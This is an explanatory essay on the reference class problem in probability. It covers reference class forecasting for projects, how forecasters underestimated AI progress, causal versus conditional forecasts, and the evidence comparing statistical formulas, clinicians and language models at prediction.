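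There may also be more than one narrowest class. Roth and Tolbert use a well-known puzzle about a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 people attending paid. The crowd includes 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine whether to use the Scouts or the Canadians, because neither group contains the other.

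Alfred must have paid, so it would be a mistake to put the chance that he didn't between 10 and 33 percent. Hardly anyone in the crowd paid, so being a Scout and being a Canadian are both strong evidence of having paid, with likelihood ratios of 891 and 198. If the two are independent, the odds that Alfred paid are 1,782 to 1. The counts prove that he paid even without that assumption. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. The counts happen to be conclusive here, and with 20 payers they would not be. But an advisor faced with conflicting rates should still first ask what they imply together.

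### Why a different theory of probability doesn't help

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only frequentism, which defines probability as a frequency within a class. If probability is a propensity, meaning a physical tendency to produce an outcome, we have to say which set-up has the tendency, a man of 45 or a man of 45 who works on roofs. If it is a credence, meaning a degree of belief, and any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, we avoid the problem but get no advice about what to believe. If credences should match known frequencies, we still have to choose which frequencies to use.

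Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, the applicant has one chance of dying this year given that he smokes and another given that he smokes and runs marathons, but no unconditional chance. This removes the need to find the one true number, but an insurer still has to choose which condition to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that switching from propensities to credences does not solve the problem, and argues that the real question is which objective facts ought to constrain our credences.

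An advisor that makes thousands of predictions can check which base rate applies more easily than one that makes a single prediction. Suppose two hospital models predict readmissions, and both match the observed rates in every group that anyone has checked. For 1,000 patients, however, the first model gives a 30 percent chance of readmission and the second gives 10 percent. Those patients form a new reference class. If 280 of them are readmitted, the second model is wrong about the group, and the hospital can correct it. Roth and Tolbert argue that by repeating this step we can avoid ending up with two equally well-supported models that disagree substantially about a large share of people. This helps a statistical risk tool a good deal, but it doesn't reveal a single patient's "true" probability or help with an event that has no large group of comparable cases to check.

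### Combining three nested classes

When one class contains another, we don't have to choose between them. Suppose the woman from the first example plans to open an Ethiopian restaurant. The table uses invented figures.

| Class | Restaurants counted | Survived three years | Typical error as a guide to her kind of restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her region | 10,000 | 60% | 12 points |
| Her city | 200 | 70% | 11 points |
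| Ethiopian restaurants in her city | 8 | 25% | 17 points |
| Combined estimate | | 56% | 9 points |

The errors in the last column are based on assumed standard deviations of 7 points for city survival rates around the regional rate and 10 points for cuisine survival rates around their city's rate. The regional figure has almost no sampling error, but the rates for her city and her cuisine may differ from it. The Ethiopian figure describes the most relevant restaurants, but it is the worst guide of the three because it covers only eight of them, and one more survivor would have raised it by 12.5 points.

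A hierarchical model combines the classes by shrinkage, one level at a time. With the formula for pseudo-counts given earlier, the regional rate is worth 48 restaurants when we estimate the city's rate, and the city's rate is worth about 21 when we estimate the rate for Ethiopian restaurants:

city: (48 × 60% + 140) / (48 + 200) = 68%

Ethiopian restaurants in the city: (21 × 68% + 2) / (21 + 8) = 56%

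This shortcut counts the eight restaurants twice. A full model avoids that by estimating all levels together, but here the answer would change by only about a point.

A plain average of the three rates is 52 percent, which is close to the hierarchical estimate only by luck. If the city had 80 Ethiopian restaurants and 20 had survived, the average would still be 52 percent, but the hierarchical estimate would drop to 34 percent because there would be far more evidence that these restaurants struggle. Averaging is reasonable mainly when an advisor has no idea how much the classes differ.

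As with the suppliers, the weights depend on the spread. If cuisines varied by 20 points instead of 10, the estimate would be 40 percent. To measure that spread, the advisor needs records of many cities and cuisines besides hers.

### Reference class forecasting for large projects

People who plan projects often have a usable reference class but don't think to use it. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they would need another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

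Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the lesson into a routine for public works in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The planner first collects completed projects of the same type, enough for statistics but similar enough to compare, and works out how far each one's final cost exceeded the estimate used in deciding to build it. The planner then places the new project in this distribution of overruns, which in practice usually means deciding what risk of an overrun is acceptable and raising the estimate accordingly. Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 corrective procedure starts from the expert's hunch and shrinks it toward the average for similar cases. Flyvbjerg's leaves much less room for hunches because they tend to reintroduce optimism.

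Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI prepared such figures for the British Department for Transport in 2004. Their reference class for rail held 46 projects. A planner had to add 40 percent to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent to cut the risk of an overrun to 20 percent. An early application was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. Its promoters had budgeted £320 million including contingencies. The reference class implied £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. The city later changed its tram plans, so nobody can check that forecast against a final cost.

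The best-known evidence for reference class forecasting is the size of the error it is meant to correct. Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl studied 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002) and found that nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 percent, and for rail it was 45 percent. These results show that ordinary estimates are too low, but testing whether reference classes give more accurate ones requires comparing methods on the same projects. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke did this in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016) and found the method more accurate than two standard techniques for both cost and duration.

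Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) disputed the underlying figures in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*. They argued that measuring from an early budget counts later changes to a project's scope as estimation errors, and that studies measuring from the signed contract find much smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that officials use the early budget to decide whether to build. The early budget does seem the right baseline for that decision, while the signed contract is better for managing a contract. The dispute is again about the reference class, since "overrun" means something different under each baseline.

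Adding a percentage to estimates also creates bad incentives, whichever class is used. A promoter who knows the ministry will add 57 percent can submit a lower estimate, and a contractor who knows the budget includes the extra money may find ways to spend it. Either response would make the relation between estimates and costs differ from the one in the table of past projects.

### When the process changes

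A past frequency is a guide to the next case only if much the same process produces both. Suppose a factory has had a fault rate of 2 percent over 10,000 units. It installs a new machine, and 6 of the next 100 units are faulty. Pooling all the data gives 2.04 percent, as if nothing had happened. Suppose the engineers thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance that the machine would raise the fault rate to 6 percent, and otherwise expected no change. The new data are about 14.5 times as likely if the rate is 6 percent as if it is still 2 percent. The chance that the process has changed therefore rises to about 62 percent, and the forecast for the next unit is

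0.62 × 6% + 0.38 × 2% ≈ 4.5%

We give the long record its weight because we assume the process hasn't changed, so more than doubling the forecast after 100 units is not an overreaction.

A base rate can also fail without a sudden change. Suppose a river has overflowed on one day in 200, a base rate of 0.5 percent. Today it is 50 centimeters below the top of its bank and rising by 20 centimeters a day. At that rate, it would be 10 centimeters over the top in three days. If such forecasts have typically missed by 30 centimeters, the chance of a flood that day is about 63 percent. The frequency of floods is a poor guide here because it leaves out how high the water is and how fast it is rising. The 63 percent forecast still takes the outside view, but its reference class is past projections of the river's level.

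Forecasters have good reason to expect little change, so it is easy for them to make the mistake of ruling it out. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that predicting no change may do well "until it doesn't", and gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance of happening each year. In every year without the catastrophe, someone who says 0 percent gets a slightly better Brier score than someone who correctly says 2 percent. There is an 82 percent chance that ten years will pass without the catastrophe, so the forecaster who wrongly says 0 percent will usually have the better score over that period.

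### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is the best-documented recent case in which good forecasters expected too little change. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament with 169 participants, including experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

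The table shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The last row refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
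| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One event with a forecast of 2.3 percent proves little, since such events should happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but weaker than four independent misses would be, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would probably have missed all four. The pattern goes back further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They guessed too low, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023. AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did, whereas in FRI's tournament the experts underestimated it by less.

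More recent forecasts have had the same fault. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he was more bullish than most, predicting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and AI seemed on track to reach that when he wrote in October.

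Forecasts were furthest off for the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of that kind. The forecasting site Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, whose median was December 2035. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), top forecasters in the summer of 2026 still gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one that year. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that on September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours,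 according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

How badly a forecast missed depends on the exact terms of the question. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains his forecast for a version in which a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so Mayland gave 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution appeared in September 2026, so it can't meet that condition before late 2028. His 2 percent forecast will probably score very well, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. The 5 percent forecast was too high if its question had the same rule, but it was far too low as a forecast of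 whether AI would find a proof.

### Did base rates fail?

This record could mean that base rates are useless for something as new as AI. It could also mean that the forecasters used the wrong rate, because they counted how often such things had happened when they should have followed the trend, as with the river.

The tournament gives some support to using "no change" as the base rate. Individual forecasters as a group failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Expecting little change therefore worked well across most subjects but badly for AI, and forecasters could not have learned this from their overall record. However, individual forecasters also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts, which FRI calculated, was about one standard deviation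 more accurate than the individuals and may have beaten the "no change" algorithm, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

The second reading fits the benchmarks better, because a test score is like the level of the river. Before the first AI gold medal in July 2025, the frequency of such medals was zero, but AI's scores in mathematics were rising. Todd's account of his own errors also supports this reading. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read the charts on a linear scale when he should have used a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling is the same size, so if progress is steady, a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent should next be nearer 8 than 6. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that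 his forecasts improved.

Forecasters should not simply expect more change, because in the same tournament they expected too much of climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Trends are also a better guide to some questions about AI than to others. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who trusted the straight lines on logarithmic charts forecast AI's capabilities well, but that such methods often can't be applied to politics or give the wrong answer there. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

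The trend reading is also much easier to apply in hindsight. Todd had two trends to choose from, and choosing between them is the reference class problem again. The trend reading is harder still to apply to the Millennium problems, because nobody measures progress on an unsolved problem over time. One was solved in the 25 years after the prizes began, which suggests a rate of 4 percent a year. Mayland thought that was too high, because the problems are about 100 years old on average. One solution among seven problems open for a century each would give just under a 1 percent chance per year that any of the remaining six is solved. The 5 percent forecast from the summer of 2026 is above both figures, so the forecasters had probably adjusted for AI, but by too little.

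FRI asked Mayland whether progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful reference class, and he said he didn't know. Benchmark scores were rising fast, but a Millennium problem calls for long and original work that no exam requires. Todd had the same doubt and gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027. The largest influence on Mayland's forecast was case-specific. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether that was hype, and he gave it enough weight to forecast 40 percent for 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the superforecasters on FRI's panel. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company was the first to solve one.

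Some of the decisive evidence wasn't public. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it tried the problems after hearing rumors of solutions and seeing a "step change in performance" in an internal model. Outsiders could not have extrapolated from that model's results. The forecasters mostly chose the wrong base rate for benchmarks, but no available rate was much use for the Millennium problems, so a less confident forecast would have been better there.

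### Why a rate may not answer "what if I do X?"

An accurate, stable base rate can still mislead someone deciding what to do. Suppose a company asks an advisor whether to hire a turnaround consultant, and the advisor has records of 1,000 companies.

| | Failed after hiring a consultant | Failed without hiring one |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in trouble | 64 of 160 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Healthy companies | 4 of 80 (5%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
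| All companies | 68 of 240 (28%) | 92 of 760 (12%) |

Companies that hired consultants failed more than twice as often as those that didn't. Yet among companies in trouble, those that hired one failed less often, and the same was true among healthy companies. The overall rates are misleading because companies in trouble are much more likely to hire consultants. A 28 percent chance of failure is the right estimate for an investor who knows only that a company has hired a consultant, but not for a manager deciding whether to hire one.

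If trouble is the only thing that affects both hiring and failure, we can adjust for it by weighting each row by its share of all companies, 20 percent in trouble and 80 percent healthy. If every company hired a consultant, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12 percent would fail. If none did, 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18 percent would. The earlier calculation from the totals gives the conditional probability that a company fails given that it has hired a consultant, whereas this one gives the causal probability that it would fail if it hired one.

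Alexander gives a political example. Perhaps the economy is more likely to be bad the year after the Democrats win an election, but voters may have turned to them because the economy was already bad, so we can't infer from this pattern what a vote for the Democrats would do.

AI systems have so far been worse at conditional forecasts than at plain ones, on which the best systems now match top human forecasters. Alexander, writing in November 2026, reports that FRI tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, and would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

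Those experts suggested building causal forecasts out of conditional ones. The advisor would forecast the economy for each combination of election result and other relevant facts, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war. It would then compare combinations that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but few enough for an AI system. At least one company already does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. As with the consultant table, a cause that nobody thought to include will distort the comparison. Including too much can also distort it. For example, if an election affects the economy by changing tax rates, an advisor that holds tax rates fixed will miss that effect.

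We never see what would have happened under the other choice, so ordinary forecasting questions can't test causal forecasts directly. FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times. They can then compare the AI's forecast with the true effect of the change. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting an economy, but Alexander hopes the gap between plain, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in both. That is still a guess.

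## Do statistical formulas predict better than experts who know the case?

An advisor with a base rate and a file of facts about the case still has to combine them. An expert who reads the file and forms a judgment is making a clinical prediction, a term that covers judgments by parole boards and admissions officers as well as doctors. An actuarial prediction comes from a fixed formula or table derived from past outcomes. A car insurer's formula, for example, uses the driver's age, accident record and address, in effect sorting drivers into many narrow reference classes and estimating a rate for each. Experts and formulas both use case-specific evidence, so the dispute is over whether expert judgment or a formula should determine how much each fact counts.

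The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the dispute famous with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He argued that on questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, a formula predicts at least as well as an expert with the same data. Some psychologists thought that formulas could not predict individual behavior at all. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes Gordon Allport's argument from 1942. Allport wrote that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life will determine what he does. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind by saying that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is useless too. That seems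 right, but it leaves open whether experts or formulas learn more from past cases.

### Three early studies

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons, 1,000 from each. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) corrected the total of 1,000 given in Meehl's book. Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offense and work history, and counted how many were favorable for each man. The base rate alone would have given every man the same forecast. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

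Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men, and Recht gives figures for two of the psychiatrists. Of the men the first psychiatrist expected to succeed on parole, 85 percent did, and of those the first expected to fail, 30 percent did. The corresponding figures were 80 and 51 percent for the second psychiatrist and 86 and 51 percent for Burgess's count, so the count was only slightly ahead of the second psychiatrist. But the psychiatrists were undecided about many of the men, while the count made a prediction for everyone, presumably including the hardest cases. Grove and Meehl, who mention three psychiatrists, describe them as slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.

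Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades gave the experts a bigger advantage. His equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, plus an interviewer's notes, more test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they interviewed each student themselves. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with women's grades and 0.35 with men's. The equation's predictions had correlations of 0.70 and 0.45.

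Phyllis Wittman (1941) compared a 30-item scale with psychiatrists' judgments in predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, using five possible outcomes from remission to no improvement. By Grove and Meehl's figures, the scale was right for about 81 percent of all 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45 percent. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the psychiatrists were. The psychiatrists also helped assess the results, which probably raised their score.

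The formulas in the parole and electroshock studies were crude. Burgess gave every factor the same weight, and Wittman set the weights by judgment, guided by earlier research. Many of Wittman's items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form in an interview. The psychiatrists' observations were evidently useful, but a fixed rule combined them better than the psychiatrists did.

### What the meta-analyses found

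Grove and Meehl collected 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's for the same people or firms, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to bankruptcies. They counted a study as favoring one method if its advantage was at least as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. The experts' training and experience made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

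Grove and Meehl called this literature "almost 100% consistent", which is true only if ties count for the formula. They justify this by saying that formulas are usually cheaper. That is a good reason to choose a formula, but the experts matched or beat the formulas on accuracy in more than half of the studies. The experts were more accurate in only 8 studies, which had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attribute those 8 results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

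*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of the same project, found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Experts were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. They did worse relative to formulas when the data included clinical interviews.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in a 2006 meta-analysis. Recht reports that 52 percent of the 48 predictions they compiled favored statistical methods, 38 percent showed no real difference and 10 percent favored clinicians. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* gives the average advantage of statistical methods in that meta-analysis as 13 percent, and 17 percent for violent or criminal behavior.

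Employers and universities still choose applicants mostly by judgment. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of these decisions. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

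| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50 percent. The gap looks smaller when expressed as the share of correct predictions. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the formula would correctly pick the better performer of two random applicants about 65 percent of the time, and the experts 59 percent. Both methods leave most of the uncertainty in place. Formulas also predict better on the data used to fit them than on new applicants. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts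 still did not predict better than the formula.

### Why formulas win

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The model separates an expert's errors into two kinds, giving evidence the wrong weight and weighting it inconsistently.

Suppose the best formula for some job has a correlation of 0.5 with performance. An expert gives each fact nearly the right weight on average, so a formula using the expert's average weights would make predictions that correlate 0.9 with those of the best formula. But the expert doesn't apply the same weights to every applicant. One applicant's test score impresses him more than another's, for no good reason, and his actual judgments correlate only 0.7 with what his average weights imply. If he has no further insight, his correlation with performance is

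0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315

If he had been perfectly consistent, he would have reached 0.45, so his slightly wrong weights reduced his accuracy much less than his inconsistency did. This also explains why a formula that copies an expert's own average weights usually predicts better than the expert.

Of course, the expert may have good reasons for treating one applicant differently. The lens model allows for this with a further term, which in this example is

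C × √(1 − 0.5²) × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.62 × C

C is the correlation between the expert's departures from his usual weights and the part of performance that the formula can't predict. The expert would need a C of about 0.22 to beat a formula that applies his usual weights every time, and about 0.30 to beat the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small. Experts may still recognize some decisive facts that no formula contains, such as a broken leg, but their adjustments in ordinary cases are mostly noise.

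Giving people more information doesn't seem to help. Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) describes a Stanford and Berkeley study in which people could compete with algorithms at predicting new arrests when there were only a few variables, but the algorithms did significantly better when there were many. That fits the finding about interviews, which supply a lot of vivid material whose predictive value is hard to judge.

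Experts also do worse partly because they get incomplete feedback. Someone who fits a formula to 3,000 parole records uses all 3,000 outcomes, but a parole board member hears about the man who commits a murder and seldom about the hundreds who stay out of trouble. Experts learn little about which facts matter from years of such feedback, which would explain why experience made so little difference in Grove and Meehl's studies.

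The weights in a formula don't have to be very accurate. Kuncel and colleagues note that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power when the weights change, unless some change sign. An employer with too few past hires to fit a formula can therefore take weights from published research, or ask several experts to set them, and then apply them consistently to every applicant. Grove and Meehl found that weights fitted to data did best, so weights from other sources are a fallback.

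### Does scoring by averages decide the contest in advance?

Recht thinks formulas win for a simpler reason. The studies score both sides by average accuracy, and he argues that this makes a statistical rule best almost by definition.

His argument starts by grouping people who have the same recorded facts, which he calls x. Any method that uses only those facts must give everyone in a group the same prediction, p. If N is the total number of people, n is the number in a group, and q is the share of that group for whom the event happened, the average score is

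the sum over all groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

S is the judges' chosen score, applied to the prediction and an outcome of 1 or 0. The only fact about a group's members in its bracket is the rate q, so the best prediction depends only on q. Under the Brier score, or any other proper scoring rule, the best prediction is q itself. A perfect forecaster limited to the recorded facts would therefore predict each narrow group's base rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines which method is best.

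The mathematics is correct, but it proves less than the studies found. Nobody knows the rates in the perfect table until the outcomes are in. A real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and its estimates could easily be worse than an expert's. The derivation doesn't imply that counting 21 equally weighted factors should match a prison psychiatrist's judgment.

The derivation also assumes that both sides have the same facts, but in most of the studies the experts had more. An expert with extra information can beat even a perfect table. In the earlier loan example, reading the files and weighing them properly improved the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.0675. The experts in those studies could therefore have won, so their failure to do so reflects how they used their information as well as the mathematics of averages.

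Recht's argument does show that an expert can't excuse a poor record by saying that each case was unique. Meehl's answer was to count how often such an expert is right when he says a case is different. Choosing another score wouldn't help the expert either, because the derivation works for any score. A hospital that considers a missed suicide a hundred times worse than a needless admission can score them that way, and the best decision will still depend only on the suicide rate among patients with the same facts.

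A more serious problem is that averages leave things out. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no score includes, and that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. This is a reason to be careful about letting a formula make the decision, especially when it applies a group's rates to individuals, but a weaker reason to ignore the formula's probability.

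He also warns that formulas become outdated as populations change, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence that changes in jobs had made hiring formulas inappropriate. Both claims can be true, because a formula can still rank people accurately after its probabilities have become wrong. If reoffending falls by half for everyone, the same people are still the riskiest, but a stated risk of 40 percent should now be 20 percent. The correlations in the hiring studies would not reveal that error.

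### Structured professional judgment

Many specialists in violence risk have settled on structured professional judgment, a compromise between unstructured judgment and actuarial tools. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* breaks an assessment into four steps: selecting risk factors, measuring them, combining them and producing an estimate. Unstructured judgment leaves all four steps to the clinician, while an actuarial tool can fix them all in advance. Structured professional judgment gives clinicians a list of factors that research has linked to violence and instructions for rating each one, but they decide whether the final risk rating is low, moderate or high. A widely used example is the HCR-20, whose 20 items cover a person's history, current mental state and future circumstances.

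People defend this approach partly because it is useful. Many actuarial tools rely heavily on past events, so a patient's score may hardly change however well treatment goes. Besides estimating risk, clinicians have to decide on treatment and supervision, which requires knowing what might set off violence in the particular patient. But assessors following the HCR-20's manual also construct a story about the individual, and people can easily find a good story more convincing than they should.

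Researchers can test what the clinician's judgment adds to these tools by comparing the clinician's final rating with a simple formula, the sum of the item ratings. Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, did this for 69 samples with 10,871 people. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that someone who goes on to offend received a higher rating than someone who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.701 for the final ratings and 0.698 for the totals, and the two differed significantly in only 8 samples.

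So the clinicians' discretion did no harm on average, a better result than the older studies suggested. It may even have helped. When Chevalier put both measures into one statistical model, a higher final rating was associated with about twice the odds of offending among people with the same total. Two equally accurate predictors can contain different information, and then it's best to use both. The natural way is to enter the clinician's rating into a formula as another input.

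However, the averages hide some large disagreements between studies. Chevalier cites a meta-analysis of sexual offending in which the total score on one such tool had an effect size of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the clinicians' final rating. In another, on aggression among hospital inpatients, the final rating did better, with an effect size of 1.16 compared with 0.65 for the total score. Perhaps clinicians judge better when they see the patient every day and soon learn whether they were right, but neither result establishes that.

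Different tools have also performed about equally well when compared with each other. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. The older version of the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, an actuarial tool, both had a pooled AUC of 0.69 for violent reoffending. The HCR-20's ten items on the patient's history alone had an AUC of 0.72, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the short version is better. This evidence is poor, because Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias and only one study reported calibration. Chevalier also notes that studies of structured judgment often test only the total scores and leave out the assessor's judgment.

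We know less than textbooks suggest about how much any structure improves on a clinician's unaided opinion. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (2021) reviewed nine earlier reviews because the quality of the evidence for the common belief that structure helps was unclear. Palo Alto University's overview reports that a 2025 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues compared structured tools directly with unaided judgment and found that the tools did better.

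Figures in the same overview suggest that a high-risk label should not be treated as a prediction of violence. In a 2012 meta-analysis covering 24,827 people, only 41 percent of those classified as high risk by tools for violent offending went on to offend violently. Of those classified as low risk, 91 percent did not.

### Which side is a language model on?

A statistical risk tool is an actuarial formula, but a language model is harder to classify. Grove and Meehl count any computer program with exactly reproducible predictions as a mechanical method, and a language model can meet that condition if it always chooses its most probable next word. But nobody has fitted an ordinary chatbot's weights to the outcomes of cases like the one in question. The chatbot learned mostly from text, including textbooks, news stories and experts' opinions, and like a clinician, it combines the facts of a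 case by a process that nobody can write down as a formula.

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with 6 conventional machine-learning models on records from intensive care and emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The conventional models trained on 6,600 patients whose outcomes were known. The language models predicted seven outcomes from a description of each patient, without this training. The table gives AUCs for four of the outcomes, from the older of two sets of records.

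| Outcome | Base rate | Best conventional model | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 46.9% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Stay of more than 14 days | 29.1% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.6% | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The best conventional models did better, typically by 10 to 20 percent, even though Wang and colleagues left them on their default settings. The one exception was an outcome on which a Gemini model narrowly won by a different measure.

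The language models did well at predicting death, where general medical knowledge helps a lot. On readmission, 13 of the 15 had AUCs below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank patients who were not readmitted above those who were. They may have rated the sickest patients as the most likely to return. But more than a quarter of the patients died in the hospital and so could not be readmitted. If the test included those patients, as it seems to have, a model trained on the outcomes would have learned this pattern. A clinician who never saw the outcomes could make the same mistake as the language models.

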